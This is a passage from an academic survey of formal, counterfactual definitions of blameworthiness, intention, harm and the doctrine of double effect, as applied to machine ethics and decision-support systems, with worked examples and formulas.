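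The degree of blameworthiness has less support. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did not test their formula on people, and neither did Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), who extended it to groups in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, though both papers mention plans for experiments. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) offers some indirect evidence. Suppose two assassins both shoot, and either bullet would have killed the victim. One shoots 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each knows this about the other. By shooting, the reliable assassin raises the probability of death from 0.1 to 1, so δ = 0.9. The unreliable one raises it only from 0.9 to 1, so δ = 0.1. If both bullets were needed, the two values of δ would be swapped. In experiments, Kirfel and Lagnado found this reversal in people's judgments of responsibility, much as Icard and colleagues found it in judgments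 of causation.

### Certain side effects and impossible influence

A plane owner puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that under the 2015 and 2018 definitions he doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, because he would plant the bomb even if they were going to die anyway. Courts in England and Wales can still convict him of murder, because a jury may infer intention if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent.

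Ashton adds a matching condition to the formula. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, given either the act or its success. An owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding can therefore obliquely intend the passengers' deaths, because they are certain to die if the plan works. The blame formula would give this owner a degree of blameworthiness of at most 0.015 for those deaths. But the man on the side track is also certain to die if the agent pulls the lever, so his death is obliquely intended too. A machine that treated oblique intent as equivalent to direct intent would need some other reason to treat the two trolley cases differently, or to allow pulling the lever at all.

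Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a different problem with the 2018 definition, which requires the intended result to be the best one possible. For example, a recommendation algorithm shows a user addictive videos to keep him watching. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the algorithm, although it can't make him do so. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues drop the requirement and hold an outcome fixed only in circumstances where the agent's choice brought it about. They prove that, under their definition, an agent who intentionally causes an outcome is always an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses their definition to distinguish deception from misleading someone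 by accident.

Ward and colleagues also suggest a behavioural test of intention, because it is hard to find out what a machine believes or values. The tester makes an outcome certain and checks whether the machine then acts differently. In their 2024 paper, they tried this on the language model GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended him to get help.

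The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, although the test, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. In a conversation, a tester can make an outcome certain only by stating that it is, and that statement may change the answer for other reasons.

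### Whose beliefs, and whose costs?

A drunk driver may believe that he is safe to drive. If blame is calculated from his own probabilities, he gets almost none for running somebody over. This can be fixed by using the probabilities he ought to have had, as with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the law makes a similar distinction. Direct and oblique intent depend on what the accused actually had in mind, while recklessness and negligence have objective elements.

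Kovacevic and colleagues found that people also care about how someone came to be ignorant. The experiments in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* suggest that this is partly because people assume that someone who avoids finding out is more likely to suspect harm. When the researchers stated what each agent believed, the gap in responsibility between deliberate and accidental ignorance shrank but didn't disappear. In *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) suggest that people also infer what would otherwise have happened and what sort of person the agent is.

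If we use the agents' own probabilities, two agents with the same beliefs and options get the same degree of blameworthiness, however they formed those beliefs. Using the probabilities each should have had can distinguish them, but then we have to decide what each should have found out before we can apply the formula, and that decision is much of the moral question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will disagree widely about what a reasonable person would believe or value.

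If responsibility depends on what an agent should know, the agent can be responsible even when acting differently would not have changed the outcome. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI system that can pass difficult cases to a human reviewer. If the system decides a case wrongly without referring it, they hold the system and the designers of its referral mechanism responsible, even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake. They reason that the system should always consider that a human might help.

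The choice of N raises the same difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the agent's own costs and N or those that society finds more reasonable, as long as the choice is stated. Qi and colleagues give the modeller even more freedom by replacing the fraction with any function of the two costs that gives a number between 0 and 1. In the farmer's case, changing N alone moved the answer from 0.20 to 0.59. Two people can use the formula to see that they disagree about how much his inconvenience matters, but not to settle the disagreement.

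### Which alternatives count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge intention by comparing the act with a reference set of alternatives, which need not include everything the agent could have done. In one example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the agent's utility, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the trouble of a rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim 8.5, so the agent saves George.

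If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the agent intended to save him and the shoes were irrelevant. But if the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent intended to protect the shoes too, because saving two people would have been better had the shoes been safe either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest that the reference set include whatever society regards as the moral choice.

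They admit that this might look ad hoc, but argue that people often compare an act with doing nothing or with what others expect, and that a small set is easier to compute with. They accept that people may disagree about which set is right. As with the ranking of worlds by normality, a modeller has to supply some moral views before the model can produce any moral judgments.

Praise requires a different comparison from blame. Suppose Bob could have shot Tom but didn't. Comparing what he did with shooting Tom would give him full credit for Tom being alive, but nobody would praise him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the agent's action with a default, usually doing nothing. They also require that the agent intended the good outcome, and they give more praise when achieving it took more effort.

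### When the harm would have happened anyway

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases to question whether people are responsible only for outcomes they could have avoided. In one such case, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used poison. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the poisoning caused Smith's death. But if Jones had been certain that Black would succeed, his degree of blameworthiness would be 0, even though he intended to kill Smith.

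Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and point out that people can hardly be certain of such things. If Jones thinks there is any chance that Black will fail, Jones has some blame. This reply doesn't help much, because if Jones thinks Black is 99% likely to succeed, Jones's blame for a deliberate poisoning is at most 0.01.

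Beckers rejects the result that nobody is responsible for the death when each member of a highly trained firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. He proposes that agents who cause an outcome are also responsible if they could have made themselves less likely to cause it without making the outcome itself more likely. Each member of the squad could have done so by not shooting. Lowering the probability of the outcome still takes priority over lowering one's own chance of causing it, because in another of his cases an assassin lowers his own chance of causing an explosion by an act that makes the explosion certain.

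Friedenberg and Halpern instead assign blame to the group first. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does the same and has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, although together they are clearly to blame. The group's blame therefore depends on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate, for example by agreeing on fines. It is low if they share no language, and high if fines would have been easy to arrange and effective.

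The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide a group's blame among its members. It averages how much a member adds to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup. In one example, a committee of seven rejects a good bill. A member who voted no, and who would have lost 2,000 units by changing her vote, gets 0.073 of the group's total blame of 0.390. If she would have lost only 500, she gets 0.120.

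Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares always add up to the blame of the whole group. The philosopher David Cooper would probably object, since he compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them.

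## How is harm defined by comparison with what would have happened?

Harm depends on what happened to the victim, whereas blame and intention depend on what an agent believed and wanted. A falling boulder can therefore harm a hiker. Philosophers usually define harm using the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world (the one most like ours) where the event doesn't occur.

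On counterfactual accounts, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they are still well off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize. The winner is still rich but would have been richer without the theft. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which summarises a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, counterfactual accounts are still dominant, and objections based on special cases have limited force.

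### Preemption, omissions and missed benefits

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) lists five serious objections to the account. Two of them, preemption and failing to benefit, matter most for the formal definitions.

The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Suzy and Billy's rocks raise the same problem for the but-for test. Hanna replies that the heart attack can harm Batman in some respect without harming him overall. Immerman defends a modified comparison in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Other philosophers argue that no repair proposed so far works.

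In Bradley's other case, Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks him into keeping it. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin, when Batman merely failed to benefit him. Klocksiem answers that whether Batman harmed Robin depends on how close Robin came to getting the clubs. If Batman's generous mood was unlikely to last, Robin might have got nothing even if Batman hadn't changed his mind at that moment.

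Hanna accepts that Batman may have harmed Robin a little. The Joker harmed Robin by preventing the gift, and he prevented it only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

Counting omissions could produce too many harms, just as it produces too many causes. Hanna replies that a failure to do something may not be an event at all. But structural causal models allow omissions to be causes, so anyone who uses one needs another way to exclude most of them. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* suggests that the comparative account's general mistake is to evaluate every act in the same way, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation. Both of the main formal definitions likewise let the modeller choose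 a baseline.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, because half of the patients treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own.

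| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues think that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived. Their formula for harm captures this preference:

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y = y* under ā | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

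Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The default action, ā, is the baseline, and y* is an outcome it might have had. U measures how good things are for the person affected. For each possible outcome of the default, the formula calculates how much better off the person would have been and weights the result by that outcome's probability, given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been worse for the person count as 0.

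Let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who died after treatment 2 had a 0.5 chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The probability of death after treatment 2 is 0.2, so its expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.

Expected benefit has a matching formula, and Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 gives 0.3 − 0 and treatment 2 gives 0.4 − 0.1, which are both 0.3. A program that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To make it avoid harm, they subtract a penalty:

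V = U − λh,

where λ is how strongly the program should avoid causing harm. Any λ above 0 favours treatment 1.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. If the assistant penalises variable returns, it never makes the trade, however strong the penalty. Instead, it scales the investment up or down or cancels it, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. If it penalises harm heavily enough, it makes the trade, which always leaves Alice better off than she would have been.

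Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to doses of aripiprazole, using a statistical model of its effect on the symptoms of schizoaffective patients. A dose slightly lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on how the model relates a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at another, and the trials couldn't measure that relationship.

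### Why outcome data can mislead a machine

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if its value depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. Survival rates, costs and users' ratings can all serve as factual objectives. An action is strictly harmful if an alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is such an alternative. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a system that maximises the objective may choose a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change.

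Two hospitals that offer the same two drugs, P and Q, illustrate the proof. In both hospitals, 80% of patients survive on either drug. In the first, P kills some patients who would have lived untreated, while Q kills nobody. In the second, the reverse is true. Because the outcome statistics are identical, a factual objective must give each drug the same score in both hospitals. If it scores P at least as high as Q, it permits the wrong drug in the first hospital; otherwise, it permits the wrong drug in the second.

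The theorem assumes a single decision, a known default and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. It also requires at least two alternatives to the default, and preferences that depend on results, so it wouldn't apply to a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

It doesn't show how often such changes happen or how much harm they do. It also doesn't imply that a counterfactual objective is enough for a system to tell the hospitals apart. Their records are the same, so the system would also have to know how the drugs work. Richens and colleagues prove that maximising V never leads to a strictly harmful choice if the system has the correct causal model. They acknowledge that a harm-averse system with a wrong model could still do damage.

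### Harm as causing someone to fall below a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm through actual causes. It gives each outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility d, which can vary with the context. An act x that led to o harmed someone if two conditions hold.

- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome was worse than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

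The harm is strict if a third condition also holds for that alternative.

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from x′. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

H2 allows other variables to keep their actual values, as in the Halpern-Pearl definition, so o′ and o″ can differ.

Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob (utility 0.5). Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely (utility 0), and the default is no injury (utility 1). If we hold fixed that the car didn't hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so H2 holds and the swerve harmed him. The harm wasn't strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash.

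Bob might insist that he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding this option to the model makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but under their definition it depends on whether alerting Bob was a real option and what would have happened if the car had done so.

### Where the two definitions disagree

For a simple omission, the definitions usually agree. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at not having them, and H1 fails. Richens and colleagues also find no harm, because they make "no gift" the default action. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and a shop assistant withheld them, both defaults would change, and the omission would count as harm under both definitions. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter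 in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in parts of Europe where tipping isn't the custom.

Preemption is harder. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. With A for Alice's theft, E for Eve's and B for whether Bob still has his clubs, the equations are

E = 1 − A and B = 1 − max(A, E).

Alice stole Bob's clubs (A = 1), so Eve did not (E = 0), and Bob lost them (B = 0). The main formula of Richens and colleagues compares this with Alice's default, "no theft". Setting A to 0 makes E = 1, so Bob still loses his clubs and the harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues can hold E at its actual value, 0. Setting A to 0 then gives B = 1, so on their account Alice harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues also think Alice harmed Bob, but they reach that answer with a second, path-specific formula, which leaves out the effect of her act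 on Eve.

They use a more complicated omission to argue that actual causation finds too much harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. With R for the rescue, S₁ and S₂ for the two shots and D for the death,

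S₁ = R, S₂ = 1 − R and D = 1 − R × (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂).

If the default is a rescue attempt, the main formula gives a harm of 0, because setting R to 1 makes S₁ = 1 and the soldier dies anyway. But under Beckers and colleagues' definition, S₁ can keep its actual value, 0. Setting R to 1 then makes S₂ = 0 and D = 0, so the officer harmed the soldier by not trying to save him.

| Case | Main formula | Path-specific formula, backup switched off | Beckers and colleagues |
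|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals before Eve can | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Officer doesn't attempt a rescue | No harm | Harm | Harm |

Richens and colleagues want the path-specific answer for the theft and the main formula's answer for the officer, but their formulas don't require this choice. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose them.

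Richens and colleagues reply that "harm" is ambiguous, so no single formula can define it. They describe two stories with identical equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly to spare him death by torture. People tend to think that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, both acts are harmful but not strictly harmful, unless the modeller gives the stories different defaults.

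Another dispute concerns a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine and sets off a rare, severe reaction. Beckers and colleagues say that the obvious default action is to prescribe that medicine, so under the formula the doctor does no harm, because the default action never counts as harmful. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone asking whether a drug harmed a patient would compare it with giving no drug.

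The two definitions also differ about treatment 1. Some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, treatment 1 harms these patients if survival is the default and both treatments are available. In the model Richens and colleagues use, the allergy is independent of everything else, so 16 of the 20 patients per 100 who die after treatment 1 are harmed in this way. Likewise, 16 of the 20 who die after treatment 2 would have survived with treatment 1 or no treatment. By this count, the treatments look equal again. A modeller can restore the difference by allowing only the comparison with no treatment.

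### What a trial cannot reveal

Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a new drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may have made no difference to anyone's survival, or it may have saved half the patients who took it and killed the other half.

| Of 100 patients | Drug changes nobody's fate | Drug changes everybody's fate |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 0 |
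| Die either way | 50 | 0 |
| Survive only with the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Survival rate with the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Survival rate without the drug | 50% | 50% |

No patient can both take the drug and not take it, so a larger trial wouldn't help. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the fraction harmed only in extreme cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the options. Otherwise, they only give limits. If p₀ is the survival rate without the drug and p₁ the rate with it, then

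max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

In the example, the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. For treatments 1 and 2, the range is 0 to 0.2, so a trial that compared each with no treatment couldn't show which of them kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues got their figures of 0 and 0.1 by stipulating how the treatments work.

Information about patients narrows the limits on how many the drug could harm. Suppose the overall survival rate is 50% with or without the drug, and a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other survive, with or without the drug, then the drug harms at most 10% of all patients. But if the drug lowers survival from 90% to 10% in one group and raises it from 10% to 90% in the other, it harms between 40% and 50% of all patients.

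Combining a trial with records of what patients choose for themselves can sometimes determine the fraction harmed exactly. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that when it does, and the fraction is above zero, the drug either can harm none of the patients who would have chosen it or can benefit none of them. The same applies to patients who would have refused it. A doctor who knows what a patient would have chosen can then decide with confidence. Comparing average survival within each group would lead to the same decision, so the counterfactual calculation adds little in these cases.

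When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm that the data allow. This is safe, but it no longer distinguishes treatment 1 from treatment 2, which was the motivation for their definition, because both have an upper limit of 0.2. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits for the harm that an AI system expects its decisions to cause. The system's behaviour narrows down these expectations but doesn't fully determine them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the fraction harmed to systems that make a series of decisions, and adds a measure of how much people lose.

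### When comparisons go in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a different problem that can arise with three or more options. In their hypothetical example, patients with latent tuberculosis have six possible outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth get 1, the rest get 4 | 3.5 |
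| Strong antibiotics | Half get 2, half get 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | One sixth get 6, the rest get 3 | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics help at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least half compared with strong ones. The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would have.

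Sawant and Stensrud recommend defining a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. Expected utilities can't produce a circular ranking, and a trial can estimate them. But this definition can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

The circle depends on counting how many patients do better or worse and ignoring by how much. The penalised utility V includes the size of each loss, and with a fixed default it gives every option a single number, so it can't produce a circle. But because the three averages are equal, its ranking here depends entirely on which option is the default. The default has no harm to subtract, so it comes out best.

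### Limiting the harm of decision support

Some decision-support systems narrow the possible answers to a short list from which an expert must choose. This can raise the expert's average accuracy, but the list can also exclude a correct answer that the expert would have chosen without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count this as harm and show how to keep its frequency below a chosen limit.

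Unlike Richens and colleagues, they start from what experts do alone and consider what would have happened with the system, so they can estimate its harm before anyone uses it. They need an assumption about how experts would respond to a shorter list, and they consider two such assumptions.

The stronger assumption is that an expert who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still includes it. Under this assumption, the list causes harm exactly when it leaves out the right answer and the expert would have chosen that answer unaided. Researchers can count these cases from experts' unaided answers, but they can't test the assumption, because they can't observe the same expert using two different lists on the same occasion.

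The weaker assumption is that experts are, on average, at least as likely to find the right answer in a shorter list that contains it. Researchers can test this by experiment, but it gives only limits:

P(right alone, answer excluded) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, answer excluded) + P(wrong alone, answer included).

The extra term allows for the worst case. When the list includes the right answer, experts fail no more often with it than without it, but those who fail with it might all have succeeded without it. Suppose an expert working alone would get 77 of 100 images right, and the system excludes the right answer for two of those 77 but includes it for 20 of the other 23. The harm then lies between 2% and 22%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between these bounds is often large in practice.

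To keep harm below a limit α under the stronger assumption, they collect n cases with known answers and count the k cases in which a given version of the system would have caused harm. They accept the version if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, a version may cause harm in at most nine of them. Longer lists exclude fewer right answers, so the method finds the shortest lists that meet the limit and also accepts any longer lists. It guarantees that expected harm stays within the limit if new cases resemble the old ones, but it doesn't protect every group of people equally.

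Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 32,431 answers from 145 people about noisy images, each with 16 possible labels. They also used 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from shortened lists. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the lists caused some harm. The versions that met the limit were usually safe but often more cautious than necessary, because the sample was small. With a 1% limit, the systems that gave the highest accuracy caused too much harm to qualify.

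All these tests used images from one source and counted every mistake equally. A doctor who overlooks a tumour does more damage than one who orders an unnecessary scan, but Straitouri and colleagues leave it to future work to weight mistakes by their consequences.

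## Which other moral rules have been written as counterfactual conditions?

A machine that never harms anyone beyond an agreed limit can still treat people wrongly by sacrificing someone to reach a good result, giving two applicants different answers because of their race, or misleading the person it is advising. Researchers have written rules against all three as counterfactual conditions, along with the test "what if everyone did that?"

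### Double effect: was the harm a means?

Philosophers trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing in self-defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with a good effect and a bad one if the act meets four conditions:

1. The act itself is not wrong.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
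3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. The good effect is large enough to compensate for the bad one.

The usual illustration compares two wartime pilots. One bombs civilians to terrify the enemy into surrendering. The other bombs a military target, knowing that this will kill the same number of civilians nearby. The doctrine forbids the terror bombing but allows the tactical bombing.

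Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, test the third condition with a counterfactual. If E is the harm and G the goal, the harm was a means if it is true that, had E not happened, G would not have happened. In the notation of structural causal models, this is

(M, u) ⊨ [E ← 0] ¬G.

They write each case as a logic program, a list of rules that state what is true if something else is.

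| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|
| The war ends if the enemy is terrified | The war ends if bombs hit the military target |
| The enemy is terrified if civilians die | |
| Civilians die if bombs hit their district | Civilians die if the pilot attacks the target |
| Bombs hit the district if the pilot attacks it | Bombs hit the target if the pilot attacks it |

The program evaluates the counterfactual in three steps, which Pereira and Saptawijaya take from Pearl. It first finds background facts that explain what happened, here that the pilot attacked. It then intervenes to make "civilians die" false, and finally derives what else would have been different. In the terror case, the enemy would not have been terrified and the war would have gone on, so the deaths were a means. In the tactical case, the bombs would still have hit the target and the war would still have ended, so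 the deaths were a side effect.

The same method can express a more permissive rule. In the loop version of the trolley problem, hitting the man is the means of saving the five, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. But 56% of respondents in one study thought diverting it was permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which allows people to act because a harm will occur, but not in order to make it occur. Pereira and Saptawijaya distinguish the two with a second counterfactual, "if the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit". This is false if he was already standing on the loop and true if the agent put him there, so triple effect permits the action in the first case and forbids it in the second.

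### When the goal would have come about anyway

Pereira and Saptawijaya's condition is a but-for test, under which a harm counts as a means only if the goal would not have been achieved without it. The test therefore gives the wrong result when something else would have achieved the goal anyway. Suppose a naval blockade would have forced the enemy to surrender that day even without the terror bombing. The war would have ended without the civilian deaths, so the program would classify them as a side effect and permit the bombing.

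A program can avoid this mistake by computing actual causes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) does this with answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. The paper uses the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome.

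In their example, one factory makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicines. Either factory's wastewater is enough to shut down a village's water supply. If both start production at once, neither is a cause under the but-for test, but both are under the NESS test. If the speaker factory's waste gets there first, only that factory is a cause under the NESS test. In the bombing case, the deaths were necessary for the terror that was enough to end the war, so even with the blockade, they were a cause of the war's end.

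Sarmiento and colleagues prefer this test to the Halpern-Pearl definition because it never requires imagining that Billy's well-aimed rock fails to hit a standing bottle. They prove that their program finds exactly the causes that satisfy their definition.

The step from causes to a moral verdict appears in an earlier program by two members of the same team and a colleague. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, test for a harmful means with four clauses. Leaving out the time variable, one of them is

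Impermissible(A) if Occurs(A), Consequence(A, E₁), Consequence(E₁, E₂), Undesirable(E₁) and Desirable(E₂).

An action is impermissible if it leads to something bad that leads to something good. The other three clauses cover cases in which one event prevents another. If the agent pushes a man in front of the trolley, the trolley hits him, and that collision prevents it from hitting the five. Pulling a switch directly prevents the trolley from hitting the five, and the death of the man on the side track prevents nothing. The solver rejects pushing the man and accepts pulling the switch.

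Berreby and colleagues trace chains of events because the but-for test can't show that Suzy broke the bottle. But they still need a counterfactual for prevention, because an action prevents a collision only if everything else the collision required was in place.

### Deleting the victim

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, remove more than the harm. They work in a logic that can represent what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. Let Γ be everything the program assumes about the situation, f the harm and g a later good effect. Let Γ₋f be what remains of Γ after deleting every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in f. Then, in simplified notation, f is a means to g if

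Γ ⊢ f, Γ ⊢ g and Γ₋f ⊢ ¬g,

where ⊢ means "proves". For instance, if we delete the stone that someone threw at a window, the window stays whole, so the throw was a means of breaking it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two trolley cases with two people on the main track. Switching the trolley to the side track still saves the two people if the bystander is deleted from the simulation, but pushing the bystander in front of the trolley is then impossible. Both actions passed every other condition the program checked, so only this clause distinguished them.

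They also add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in this situation. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2018), they express part of it as a belief that the agent would not perform the act in a different situation. To evaluate "if φ, then ψ", their program looks for a subset of its assumptions that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. This test is very permissive, so someone still has to decide which assumptions to keep. Suppose the program assumes that a match is dry, that dry matches light when struck and that this one did not light. If it keeps the first two assumptions, it can prove that the match would have lit if struck, but if it keeps only the third, it can prove the opposite.

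### How close is a harm to its means?

Philosophers have a more basic objection to the third condition. Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so the bomber could claim that their actual deaths were a side effect. *Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that he makes them seem dead by killing them, and therefore intends their deaths.

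This reply creates a problem, which *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) illustrates with a woman who can stop a potentially lethal attacker only by using a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to incapacitate him and merely foresees his death. But if the bomber kills people as a means of making them seem dead, it is hard to deny that she kills the attacker as a means of incapacitating him.

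In Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs, whether the civilians' deaths count as a means of ending the war depends on how the programmer writes the rules. If the civilians seem dead because they are dead, preventing their deaths keeps the war going, so the deaths count as a means. If the bombs separately kill them and make them seem dead, the war ends even without the deaths, so terror bombing becomes permissible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention has the same weakness, since its result depends on whether the collision and the man's death are separate variables.

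Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test gives better answers here. If the civilians are deleted, there is nobody to seem dead, so their deaths were a means under either set of rules. The woman survives if the attacker is deleted, so his death was not a means to her survival. However, the test would forbid a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient's life, because deleting the patient leaves nobody to save. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

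The philosopher Warren Quinn revised the doctrine similarly. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to benefit from their involvement, whether or not the harm is useful. By this test the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the test also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others, whom most people consider a hero. Quinn can answer that his version doesn't forbid such acts outright and only requires a larger benefit to justify them.

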